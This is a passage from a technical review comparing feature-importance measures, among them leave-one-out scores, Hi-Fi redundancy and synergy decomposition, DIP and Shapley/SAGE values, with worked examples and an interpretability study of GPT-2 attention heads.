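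Verdinelli and Wasserman also describe decorrelated LOCO, which asks what the score would be if the feature were independent of the others but the relationship between features and target stayed the same. We combine the feature's value from one case with the other features' values from another case, and run the full model on these mixtures. Write f(x, z) for the model's output and f̄(z) for its average over all values of x. The decorrelated score is the average of

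(f(x, z) − f̄(z))²

over independently drawn x and z, divided by the variance of the feature. For a linear model this is again the squared coefficient. The method resembles the randomised inputs of Janzing and colleagues, and it has the same weakness: many of the mixtures never occur in reality.

For example, if X₂ = −2 and the correlation is 0.9, X₁ averages −1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44. Pairing that X₂ with X₁ = 2 gives a point more than eight standard deviations away, where the model has no data. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, the target was 5X₁ plus noise, and X₂ was three times the square of X₁ plus noise. The correct score was 25, but the estimate was much too low because the model had to extrapolate to combinations that were rare in its training data.

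The decorrelated score is also more sensitive to errors in the model. It shifts in proportion to the error, while the plain score shifts with the error's square, so an error of 0.1 might move the decorrelated score by about 0.1 and the plain score by about 0.01. A correction exists in theory, but it requires estimating the joint distribution of the features. This works worst when correlation is high, which is when the decorrelated score would be most useful.

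With exact copies, the data don't determine the decorrelated score, and its confidence interval is infinitely wide. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider this more honest than a score of zero. The three equivalent formulas show that no amount of data could determine how much each copy contributes.

#### Weighting the training data

*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) describes a way to correct for correlation between features during training. In its opening example, the target is X₁ + X₂ plus noise, and these two features have a correlation of 0.5. Three irrelevant features have a correlation of 0.8 with both of them and with one another. A random forest's built-in importance measure ranks all three irrelevant features above X₁ and X₂.

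An ideal leave-one-out score would rank these features correctly. The irrelevant features score zero because they add nothing once the model has X₁ and X₂. But X₁ and X₂ score only about 0.04 each, out of a joint total of 3, so the difference from zero could be hard to detect in a small sample.

To measure a feature's importance, Fröhlich and colleagues give more weight to training cases with unusual combinations of values, so that the feature is no longer correlated with the others in the weighted data. The model then relies heavily on a few cases, which makes its predictions less accurate. Users can balance prediction accuracy against the quality of the importance scores by setting a minimum effective number of cases.

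#### Disentangled Feature Importance

Du and colleagues transform the features into independent hidden variables, compute the leave-one-out scores of those, and then pass the scores back to the original features. The share of a hidden variable's score that a feature receives depends on how strongly the feature responds to that variable. In our examples, the transformation is

X₁ = 0.847Z₁ + 0.531Z₂,  X₂ = 0.531Z₁ + 0.847Z₂,

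where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent with variance 1. The sum X₁ + X₂ is then 1.378(Z₁ + Z₂), so each hidden variable has a score of 1.378² = 1.9. The squares of 0.847 and 0.531 are 0.718 and 0.282, which add up to 1, so each feature also gets 0.718 × 1.9 + 0.282 × 1.9 = 1.9. For the difference, the same steps give 0.1 each. The scores now add up to the correct totals, 3.8 and 0.2, and they distinguish the two cases.

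Du and colleagues tested the method on a target of 5X₁ plus noise. There were ten features, and only X₁ and X₂ were correlated. The table shows the value each measure should have with perfect models.

| Measure | X₁, X₂ at correlation 0.2 | X₁, X₂ at correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score | 24, 0 | 9, 0 |
| Divided by unexplained variance | 25, 0 | 25, 0 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 25, 0 | 25, 0 |
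| Disentangled Feature Importance | 24.5, 0.5 | 17, 8 |

The simulation used 2,000 cases and random forests, with 100 repetitions. At a correlation of 0.2, every method identified X₁ as the important feature. At 0.8, the leave-one-out score of X₁ fell as expected, while decorrelated LOCO and the disentangled score both stayed at 16 or more. The score divided by unexplained variance also fell, although its ideal value doesn't change. This is probably due to the bias that Verdinelli and Wasserman found in random forests, rather than a flaw in the definition.

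The disentangled score of 8 for X₂ is the most controversial result. X₂ does not appear in the formula for the target, and withholding it does not raise the prediction error. Yet X₂ alone would explain 0.8² × 25 = 16, so it carries much of the signal. Du and colleagues say that a high score means only that a feature carries much of the signal, not that the model needs it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that the method inflates the importance of irrelevant features and leads to many false discoveries. Their objection is decisive for choosing which sources to collect or keep, because a user could pay for X₂ and gain no accuracy.

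The method doesn't correct for every kind of synergy. If Y is the product of two independent normal features, there is no correlation to remove. Each feature gets a score of 1 out of a total of 1, so the scores again add up to twice the total.

These scores also depend on which hidden variables we choose. For exact copies with Y = X₁ + X₂, the transformation used above gives each copy a score of 2, taken as the limit when the correlation approaches 1. Du and colleagues instead use one hidden variable that equals both copies and a second, unrelated one, which gives each copy the full 4. They acknowledge that changing the transformation changes the quantity being measured, and advise reporting the choice and checking whether the conclusions depend on it.

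## Splitting a contribution into unique, redundant and synergistic parts

The scores discussed so far give each source a single number, in which redundancy and synergy can cancel out. Several methods instead give separate numbers for what a source contributes regardless of which other sources are available, what it shares with them, and what it adds only in combination with them.

### Partial information decomposition

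This three-way split comes from information theory. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the information that two sources give about a target into four parts: U₁ and U₂, which are unique to each source, the redundancy R and the synergy S. Under log loss, these parts are related to the scores by

total = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

standalone score of X₁ = U₁ + R

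standalone score of X₂ = U₂ + R.

Subtracting the last line from the first gives

leave-one-out score of X₁ = U₁ + S.

So the leave-one-out score includes synergy and excludes redundancy, while the standalone score does the opposite. The difference between them is S − R, the balance from the previous section. We can measure three quantities but have four unknowns, so we need another equation to find S and R separately.

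Williams and Beer filled the gap by defining redundancy. For each possible outcome of the target, they calculate how much information each source gives about that outcome, take the smallest amount, and average over the outcomes. Suppose a light is red, amber or green with equal probability, and one sensor detects only red while another detects only green. Together they identify the colour, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and each alone gives 0.92 bits. By this definition, 0.58 bits are redundant, because either sensor alone narrows three colours down to two or fewer. Each sensor also gives 0.33 unique bits, and 0.33 bits are synergistic, because only the two together can confirm amber. S − R is −0.25, which doesn't show that there is any synergy.

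Critics soon objected that the definition can assign redundancy to sources that have nothing in common. Suppose the two sources are independent fair bits and the target is the pair of them. Each source provides one bit of information about every outcome, so the definition gives a redundancy of one bit. They proposed an identity axiom requiring that, when the target is a copy of the sources, the redundancy equal the mutual information between the sources, which is zero in this example.

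*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that, with three sources, no decomposition can satisfy both this axiom and Williams and Beer's axioms without negative parts. Suppose the sources are two independent fair bits and their XOR, and the target is all three bits, which together hold 2 bits of information. No two sources share information, but any two determine the third, so each source's one bit is redundant with the other pair. These three redundant parts add up to 3 bits, so the remaining parts must add up to −1 bit.

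Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 competing approaches and find no consensus on which is best. The number of parts grows quickly, from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 166 with four, because there are parts for cases such as information that is redundant between one source and a combination of two others.

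### Hi-Fi

Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, avoid most of this complexity by giving each feature only three numbers, calculated from prediction errors. Their method is called Hi-Fi, for "high-order interactions for feature importance". For a feature X and any set z of the other features, define

gain of X given z = error with z − error with z and X.

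If z is empty, the gain is the standalone score, and if z contains all the other features, it is the leave-one-out score. Hi-Fi looks for the sets that make the gain as small and as large as possible, and defines

U = smallest gain

R = standalone score − smallest gain

S = largest gain − standalone score.

The three parts add up to the largest gain, which can exceed the ordinary leave-one-out score. The table applies the definitions to examples from the previous section.

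| Target | Standalone score | Leave-one-out score | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂, correlation 0.9 | 3.61 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 3.42 | 0 |
| X₁ − X₂, correlation 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.18 |
| XOR of two bits | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hidden signal, ten noisy series | 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.491 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same leave-one-out score but very different profiles. Hi-Fi also handles suppressor variables well. When the target is s and the features are s + d and d, the second feature gets U = 0 and S = 0.5, which shows that it helps only in combination with the first.

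With just two features, however, there are only two gains to compare, and one of them is the standalone score, so either R or S must be zero. In Williams and Beer's terms, Hi-Fi then makes the unique part as large as the equations allow and gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy.

With more features, both R and S can be positive, but R still misses some redundancy. Suppose the target is a XOR b, and the model also receives an exact copy of a. The standalone score of a is zero. Its gain is 0.25 given b and zero given the copy, so U = 0, R = 0 and S = 0.25. R is zero even though the copy can fully replace a, because R only covers redundancy in what a feature predicts alone. Partial information decomposition has a separate part for this case, which is one reason it has so many parts.

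#### Searching for the sets

With n other features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so Hi-Fi normally uses a greedy search. To find the largest gain, it starts with no other features, tries each one and picks the one that raises the gain of X the most. It then looks for a second feature to add to the first, and so on. The search for the smallest gain works the same way, but picks the feature that lowers the gain the most.

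Before adding a feature, the method checks whether its effect could be due to chance. It shuffles the feature's values among the cases, which preserves their distribution but breaks any link with X or the target, and recalculates the gain. It repeats this many times and adds the feature only if the real values change the gain more than nearly all of the shuffles do. The threshold accounts for the number of features tried. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues also searched every set of features in their datasets and got the same results.

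A greedy search can still fail when no single step helps. Suppose the target is the parity of three bits. The first bit has zero gain alone or given either one of the other bits, but a gain of 0.25 given both. The search stops after its first step and finds no synergy, although the target depends entirely on synergy among the three bits.

#### Tests on simulated data

The first test has seven input features and the target

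Y = a₁ + b₁ + c + d₁d₂ + a little noise.

The model never receives a₁ or b₁. It receives a₂ and a₃, which are correlated with a₁ but work as suppressors for each other, and b₂ and b₃, which are both correlated with b₁ and overlap. The other inputs are c, d₁ and d₂, which are independent of everything else. From the correlations that Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues chose, we can work out the values for perfect predictors:

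| Feature | Leave-one-out score | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ | 0.563 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.313 |
| a₃ | 0.403 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.313 |
| b₂ | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.087 | 0 |
| b₃ | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d₁, d₂ (each) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hi-Fi correctly identified the role of every feature when it used regression with squares and products of the inputs. The most useful distinction it made is between c and d₁, which have the same leave-one-out score even though c helps prediction on its own and d₁ helps only in combination with d₂.

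The second test used 4,752,682 simulated particles from electron-proton collisions, and the task was to tell protons from pions, which are much lighter. Velocity had a large unique part and was synergistic with momentum, while momentum had only a small unique part. This makes physical sense because velocity and momentum together determine a particle's mass. The scattering angle had predictive value alone, but it was redundant once velocity and momentum were known, so its leave-one-out score barely reflected that value.

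### Interactions and dependencies

Hi-Fi puts synergies with different origins under S. The features a₂ and a₃ are synergistic only because they are correlated, whereas d₁ and d₂ are synergistic because the target contains their product.

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, separate these two causes with a method called DIP. Besides the full model, they fit one model on X alone, one on all the other features, and an additive model. The additive model is the sum of a function of X and a function of the other features, so it can't use any combination of X with the rest. Under squared loss, they define

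interaction surplus = error of the additive model − error of the full model

main-effect dependence = standalone score of X + standalone score of the rest − fall in error from the additive model.

The leave-one-out score is then

standalone score + interaction surplus − main-effect dependence.

For X₁ + X₂ at a correlation of 0.9, this gives 3.61 + 0 − 3.42 = 0.19. For X₁ − X₂, it gives 0.01 + 0 + 0.18 = 0.19. The 0.18 counts as synergy under Hi-Fi, but here it is a *negative dependence* because an additive model can predict X₁ − X₂ perfectly. For XOR, the result is 0 + 0.25 − 0, so the whole score comes from the interaction.

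An example from König and colleagues shows why dependence between inputs can help prediction. Students gain 4 points in an exam for doing their homework and 2 for attending a review session, but those who did their homework tend to skip the session. Attendees and non-attendees both average 3 points, so attendance alone predicts nothing. Once we know who did the homework, attendance predicts a 2-point difference, and its leave-one-out score is 0.75. There is no interaction, because the session adds 2 points whether or not a student did the homework.

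Correlated features don't always have a main-effect dependence. Suppose two numbers from 0 to 99 always have the same first digit but independent second digits, and the target is the sum of the second digits. The numbers are strongly correlated, but the digit they share doesn't help predict the target, so the dependence is zero.

The interaction surplus also depends on how correlated the features are, not just on whether the formula for the target contains a product. If Y = X₁X₂ and the features are uncorrelated, the surplus is all of Y's variance. At a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.02 out of a variance of 1.81. The features are then nearly equal, so their product is close to the average of their squares, which an additive model can compute.

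DIP has two drawbacks compared with Hi-Fi. Its dependence term is again a net value, so redundancy and suppression can cancel each other out, and DIP doesn't show which other features are involved unless we repeat the analysis for pairs.

In data on house prices in 20,433 Californian districts, longitude and latitude had the highest leave-one-out scores. DIP attributed most of this to interactions, as expected, since locating a district requires both. Proximity to the ocean and income were good predictors alone but had low scores because other features could replace them.

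### A limit on withholding tests

König and colleagues also use an example in which interaction and dependence cancel exactly. They compare two datasets with normally distributed features of variance 1:

- A: Y = X₁ + X₂, with uncorrelated features.
- B: Y = X₁ + X₂ + √6 X₁X₂, with a correlation of 0.5.

In dataset A, the variance of Y is 2, and each feature explains 1. In dataset B, X₁ + X₂ has a variance of 3 and √6 X₁X₂ has a variance of 6 × 1.25 = 7.5. The two parts are uncorrelated, so the total is 10.5. If we know only X₁, our best guess for X₂ is 0.5X₁, and the best prediction of Y is

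1.5X₁ + 0.5√6 X₁².

Its variance is 2.25 + 3 = 5.25, exactly half of the total. By symmetry, X₂ alone also explains half. As shares of the variance of Y, the errors are therefore identical:

| Model | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|
| No features | 100% | 100% |
| X₁ only | 50% | 50% |
| X₂ only | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |
| Additive model with both | 0% | 26% |

The first four rows cover every set of features we could withhold. Any score calculated only from these average errors, including leave-one-out scores, group scores and Shapley values, must therefore be the same for both datasets, however much data we have. Hi-Fi gives every feature U = 50%, R = 0 and S = 0 in both datasets, even though the features in B interact and overlap.

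The last row distinguishes the datasets because it limits how the model can use the features instead of which features it receives. The best additive approximation to X₁X₂ in dataset B is 0.4(X₁² + X₂²) − 0.3, which leaves an error of 2.7, or 26% of the variance. DIP therefore gives each feature a standalone score of 50%, an interaction surplus of 26% and a dependence of 26%.

The proof concerns average squared errors, but we can learn more from individual cases. If we predict from X₁ alone, the typical error size is the same for every value of X₁ in A, but varies with X₁ in B.

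*A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (Shamail and McWhite, 2025) proposes a method with the same limit. It adds features to a model in random orders and records how much each one reduces the error. A pair is redundant if only the first feature added reduces the error, and synergistic if only the second does. The L-score summarises this pattern on a scale from −1 (synergy) to 1 (redundancy). In both A and B, each feature removes half of the variance whether it is added first or second, so the method records the same gains for both. The method worked in simulations with pure redundancy or pure synergy, where the two cannot cancel each other.

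### Stochastic Hi-Fi

Hi-Fi and DIP refit models, so they measure what features could contribute to a prediction. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) adapts Hi-Fi to show what a particular trained model uses. This version, Stochastic Hi-Fi, keeps the real values of the features in a set C, replaces the others with values drawn at random from a baseline, and averages the loss over many draws. It defines U, R and S as Hi-Fi does, but uses these averaged losses instead of the errors of refitted models.

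This can change the results considerably when features are duplicates. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are exact copies with variance 1 and Y = X₁ + X₂. After refitting, each copy has U = 0 and R = 4. With masking, the profile depends on which formula the model learned:

| Model | Profile of X₁ | Profile of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂ | U = 2, R = 4, S = 0 | U = 2, R = 4, S = 0 |
| 2X₁ | U = 8, R = 0, S = 0 | U = 0, R = 0, S = 0 |

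For these figures, when we mask both copies, we take the replacements from the same random case, so they are equal. If we draw them separately, R in the first row falls from 4 to 2, so the choice of baseline alone can halve the apparent redundancy.

#### The three-bit theorem

Many methods give each pair of features a single interaction score, which users read as synergy if positive and redundancy if negative. Aghilar and colleagues prove that these scores can be misleading when the target is the parity of three fair bits. One family of methods gives every pair a score of zero. Another spreads the three-way effect over the pairs, giving each 1/4 or −1/4. The sign depends only on whether the parity is 1 or 0, so a negative score doesn't indicate redundancy.

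Stochastic Hi-Fi gives each bit U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2. Masking any bit makes the model's answer wrong half the time, so the loss is 1/2. Restoring the last missing bit removes this loss, while restoring a bit earlier has no effect. Refitting would give S = 1/4, as with the XOR of two bits.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Aghilar and colleagues say that it covers this example and is not a general impossibility result. It shows that pair scores cannot represent a three-way effect, but a single score for the whole triple could, and they calculate one in their proof. The three-part profile also loses information. The XOR of two bits gives each bit the same profile as in the three-way example, so we also need to know which set gave the largest gain to tell how many bits interact.

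In tests with trained networks on data with eight features in known roles, the estimated values of U correlated with the true roles at 0.98, and those of S at 0.85. For R the correlation was only 0.19, and it varied widely between runs. One possible reason is that masking measures how a network relies on overlapping features, which may differ from how much the features overlap in the data. The section on gradient methods covers Aghilar and colleagues' tests of the method on chest X-rays.

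### Attention heads in GPT-2

The sources can also be parts of the model itself. Aghilar and colleagues applied Stochastic Hi-Fi to attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. They tested GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads in 12 layers, on a task that researchers had already studied in detail. Given a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". They measured performance as the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the repeated name.

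They selected ten heads with known roles and masked each one by replacing its output with its average output over a set of altered sentences. They tested all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of these heads on five samples of prompts. The single-head score below is the gain from restoring one head while the other nine remain masked. A head's name gives its layer and its number within the layer.

| Head | Role | Single-head score | U | R | S |
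|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | Copies a name to the output | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 9.6 | Copies a name to the output | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 8.6 | Suppresses the repeated name | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 5.5 | Detects repetition | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |

Restoring head 10.0 alone makes the answer slightly worse. With the most helpful set of other heads present, restoring it improves the answer by −0.235 + 1.018 = 0.783. This fits its role, since it copies names and needs other heads to indicate which name to avoid. Restoring one head at a time would not have revealed this contribution.

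The evidence about redundancy is weaker. Head 9.6 has the highest R in this group, and Aghilar and colleagues connect it with backup heads, which take over when the main name-copying heads are missing. But its R of 1.368 is far larger than its single-head score of 0.153. Other heads can replace only what a head contributes, so at most 0.153 of head 9.6's R can be redundancy in the ordinary sense. The other 1.214 reflects how much the head *harms* the answer in its worst context.

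A larger run with 26 heads included six that Aghilar and colleagues label as backups. Their R values were only between 0.02 and 0.19, and all six had negative single-head scores. They could still be backups, because a backup head also depends on the heads that suppress the repeated name, and the single-head score masks those too. As with the copied bit in the XOR example, R can't show that one source could replace another if neither works alone.

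Pairs of heads gave clearer evidence of redundancy. Heads 3.0 and 5.5 had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy, which makes sense because both detect the repeated name. The paper also describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but its figures for the ten heads contradict this. Synergy averaged 0.272 and redundancy 0.165 among the name-copying heads, while the averages were 0.200 and 0.039 among the heads that suppress the repeated name.

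The profiles also depend on which heads we include. In the run with 26 heads, the single-head score of head 10.0 fell to −0.616 and its S rose to 1.593. The single-head score of head 8.6 fell from 0.467 to 0.017, because 16 heads that had been working before were now masked too.

### Models, baselines and the cost of searching

Like the plain leave-one-out score, all of these methods depend on what the predictor can represent, so Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues suggest checking whether the conclusions hold for several kinds of model.

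The choice of model also limits what a positive S can mean. *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (Ontivero-Ortega, Fania and colleagues, 2025) uses Hi-Fi with linear regression to predict deaths from Alzheimer's disease in 107 Italian provinces from 32 features. Ozone, nitrogen dioxide and PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) had the most synergy. Mortality from circulatory disease had the most total predictive value, but most of it was redundant. The density of urban green areas was barely correlated with deaths (−0.07) but was synergistic with pollution, and the paper suggests that green areas may reduce the effects of pollutants.

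The analysis can't support that suggestion because it uses a linear model, in which each feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others. The synergy can therefore come only from correlations between features, as with X₁ − X₂. Testing whether green areas change the effect of pollution would require a model with interactions, and DIP could then measure how much those interactions contribute.

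The same paper also calculates U, R and S for individual cases from each case's squared errors. Like other single-case scores, these values can be negative. Their averages equal the overall U, R and S.

The choice of baseline also affects scores computed by masking. Aghilar and colleagues compared random bits with values resampled from the data and found median changes of about 10% in R and 5% in S. They treat the baseline as part of the score's definition and recommend reporting results for several plausible baselines.

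The number of sets to test doubles with each additional feature. Testing all 1,024 subsets of ten attention heads took about 21 minutes on one processor, but 26 heads have 67 million subsets and the 32 features in the Alzheimer's data have 4.3 billion. For those 32 features, a greedy search tests at most 496 candidate sets per feature in each direction, not counting the shuffled versions. DIP needs only three extra models per feature. The exhaustive version of the L-score tries every order of adding features, which would mean 3.6 million sequences for ten features, although these involve only 1,024 different sets.

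Stochastic Hi-Fi can also test a random sample of the sets. If the sample misses the sets with the smallest and largest gains, U is too high, while R and S are too low. Noise has the opposite effect, because the smallest and largest of many noisy estimates tend to be too extreme. Suppose a useless head has a true gain of zero in all 512 contexts that the other nine heads provide, and each estimate has an independent error of about 0.01. The smallest and largest estimates will then typically be around −0.03 and 0.03, so the head will falsely appear to have a little redundancy and synergy.

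## Comparison with Shapley values

How much a source reduces prediction error depends on which other sources the model already has. Hi-Fi reports the smallest and largest of these reductions, while the Shapley value averages them. Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the sources, and the winnings are the reduction in prediction error.

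### An average of leave-one-out scores

Suppose we give a model its sources one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of source j is the average fall in error when j arrives. With d sources, this is

Shapley value of j = Σ w(S) × [error with S − error with S and j],

w(S) = |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!,

where the sum runs over every set S of the other sources, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of sources in S. As Verdinelli and Wasserman point out, each bracket is the leave-one-out score of j in a smaller model that has only S and j. The Shapley value is therefore a weighted average of leave-one-out scores.

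The weights for each size of S add up to 1/d, so the standalone score (S is empty) and the ordinary leave-one-out score (S contains all the other sources) each have weight 1/d. With two sources, the Shapley value is the average of these two scores. For X₁ + X₂ at a correlation of 0.9, it is (3.61 + 0.19)/2 = 1.9. The table applies the same rule to other earlier examples.

| Target | Source | Standalone score | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
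|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂, correlation 0.9 | either | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| X₁ − X₂, correlation 0.9 | either | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| X₁ + X₂, exact copies | either | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| XOR of two bits | either | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Signal s | s + d | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Signal s | d | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Shapley values add up to the joint total, so they avoid the distorted proportions that come from dividing leave-one-out scores by their sum. For the target (a XOR b) + c, the leave-one-out scores gave a and b together two thirds of the importance. The Shapley values are 0.125 each for a and b and 0.25 for c, so the pair gets half, which matches its share of the variance.

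But the average hides whether a source is redundant or synergistic. Compare a target that is the parity of ten fair bits with a target that is a single fair bit, of which the model receives ten copies:

| Target | Source | Standalone score | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten bits | each bit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| One bit, ten copies | each copy | 0.25 | 0 | 0.025 |
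| a XOR b, with two copies of a | each copy of a | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |

All of these sources have a Shapley value of 0.025, even though removing one parity bit makes the prediction worthless and removing one copy does not increase the error. In the last row, only the Shapley value detects the source. A copy of a is useless alone and replaceable when all the sources are present, but it helps a model that has b and lacks the other copy. Morzywołek and colleagues list the same three situations among those in which the measures disagree.

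### Error, output and cost

Schwab and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Shapley values measure a feature's contribution to the model's output, whereas their score measures its contribution to reducing the error. They said this "subtle change in definition" reduces the computation required from factorial to linear in the number of features.

The saving is real, but it has nothing to do with measuring error. It comes from testing one set of other sources per feature instead of all of them, as the rest of their own sentence implies. Whether to measure output or error is a separate choice:

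| | One set per source | All sets |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output | Masking one feature at a time | SHAP |
| Change in error | Leave-one-out score | SAGE |

The number of orders grows factorially with the number of sources, but many orders involve the same sets, so exact Shapley values require only one model per set. With ten sources, that is 1,024 models, compared with 11 for the leave-one-out scores. With 30 sources, it is about 1.07 billion, compared with 31.

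*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces SAGE, short for Shapley Additive Global Importance. SAGE masks features in one trained model and averages the model's outputs over many replacement values before computing the loss. Under log loss with an ideal model, a feature's SAGE value is a weighted average, over all sets of other features, of the mutual information between the feature and the target given that set.

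To avoid going through every set of features, SAGE picks a random case and a random order, reveals the features one by one, and records how much the loss falls at each step. With d features, n repetitions and m random fill-ins for the missing values, this takes about n × m × d runs of the model. The variance of the estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when the largest standard error is about 1% of the range of the scores.

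Measuring error lets SAGE detect problems that a score based on the model's output could miss. Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in a test set from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns. The model still used the month as before, but its predictions got worse and the month's SAGE value fell sharply.

A second approach is to refit the model for only a sample of the sets. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, prove that the estimates converge as fast as possible if the number of sampled sets is proportional to the number of cases. With 30 sources and 1,000 cases, this might mean drawing around 1,000 sets instead of fitting a billion models. Because some sets are drawn repeatedly, there would be fewer fits than draws, but still far more than the 31 needed for leave-one-out.

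### Do Shapley values predict a set's performance?

Covert and colleagues tested whether the sum of a method's scores for a set of features predicts how well a model trained on that set will perform. For each of five datasets, they retrained models on several thousand sets of features and correlated each model's performance with the total score of its features.

| Method | Bank marketing | Bike demand | Credit quality | Breast cancer type | MNIST |
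|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (refitting) | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.262 | −0.037 | −0.454 |
| Standalone score | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.872 | 0.487 |
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.487 |

The leave-one-out scores failed on MNIST because removing one pixel hardly affects a retrained model, so the scores were mostly noise. This is good evidence against adding up leave-one-out scores when many features overlap. It is weaker evidence for Shapley values, which are by construction the additive scores that best fit the performance of all feature sets under a particular weighting. The standalone scores did about as well as SAGE on the last three datasets and need only one small model per feature.

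### The axioms and what they assume

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** if two sources add the same amount to every set, they get the same value.
- **Dummy:** a source that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each source's value is the sum of its values for the two.

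The leave-one-out score and the standalone score both satisfy the last three axioms. For instance, if two sources contribute equally when added to any set of the other sources, withholding either one changes the leave-one-out prediction error by the same amount. The axiomatic case for preferring Shapley values therefore depends on efficiency.

Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that efficiency makes sense for features. Players in a game have to divide a fixed sum of money, but there is no obvious reason why importance should be additive, especially when features interact. In the XOR example, each bit has a Shapley value of 0.125, although adding a bit lowers the error by either 0 or 0.25.

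A leave-one-out score of 7.2 means that the error rises by 7.2 when we drop the feature. A Shapley value of 7.2 means that if we added the features in a random order, adding this one would lower the error by 7.2 on average. This definition is precise, but few people collect data this way, and the value doesn't measure how much the error would rise if they dropped the feature.

Another objection is that most of the smaller models predict badly, so it is unclear why a feature's performance in them should count. With 30 features, half the weight goes to models that have at most 14 of the other 29. *Regional Explanations* (2026) similarly argues that an average over all models may not reflect what a feature does in the best ones. However, a duplicated feature can only improve a model that lacks the other copies. If we ignored the smaller models, duplicated features would score zero again, which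 is the problem Shapley values are supposed to solve.

### Four cases

Verdinelli and Wasserman illustrate the effect of correlation with the target

Y = βX₁ + γX₂ + γX₃ + … + γX_d + noise,

where each feature has variance 1 and we want the importance of X₁. The features are either independent or exact copies of one another.

| Case | Coefficients | Features | Leave-one-out score of X₁ | Shapley value of X₁ |
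|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | γ = 0 | independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | γ = 0 | exact copies | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | β = 0 | independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | β = 0 | exact copies | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

In case 2, the target depends on X₁ alone, but both measures are small when d is large. In case 4, X₁ does not appear in the formula, yet its Shapley value can be large. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that both measures can mislead when features are correlated.

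Their 2023 preprint gives the last entry as γ²d², which can't be right. If all the features are copies, Y equals (d − 1)γX₁ plus noise, so together they explain a variance of γ²(d − 1)². Each of the d copies gets an equal share of this, γ²(d − 1)²/d, by symmetry and efficiency. With ten features and γ = 1, the total is 81 and each share is 8.1, but the printed formula gives X₁ alone 100. A more general formula earlier in the preprint agrees with the corrected value.

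Their point holds even after the correction, because 8.1 is still a lot for a feature that isn't in the formula. But the correction also shows a weakness in the example. If β in case 2 equals (d − 1)γ in case 4, the two cases produce exactly the same data. With ten features, β = 9 and γ = 1, X₁ has a Shapley value of 8.1 in both. That value seems too low if we believe that only X₁ matters and too high if we believe that only the other features do.

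Correlation also affects Shapley values when the features are not exact copies. For X₁ + X₂, as the correlation ρ goes from 0 to 1, each feature's Shapley value, 1 + ρ, rises from 1 to 2, while its leave-one-out score, 1 − ρ², falls from 1 to 0. The two measures also moved in opposite directions in two of Verdinelli and Wasserman's four simulations. They still recommended a slightly modified LOCO when their paper appeared in a journal in 2024.

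### The case for sharing credit

Williamson and Feng argue that Shapley values address the problem of correlated features. Two identical copies of a predictive feature get the same positive value, instead of the zero that leave-one-out gives each of them, and the values of all the features add up to the total. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that Shapley values have these properties but doubt that they solve the problem, because each copy's value shrinks as the number of copies grows.

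Adding up the copies' shares only partly solves the problem. In case 2, the d shares of β²/d correctly add up to β². But when inputs interact, a copy can shift credit to other sources. For a XOR b, each bit has a Shapley value of 0.125. If we add a second copy of a, the two copies get 0.042 each, or 0.083 together, and b rises to 0.167. The copy contains no new information, but adding it raises b's share of the credit from half to two thirds.

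The equal treatment of copies also depends on how SAGE fills in missing features. By definition, SAGE draws them from their distribution given the known features, but the practical algorithm draws them without regard to the known features. If a model computes 2X₁ and X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, the practical algorithm gives all the credit to X₁. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut makes the values reflect the model's mechanism more and the features' information less.

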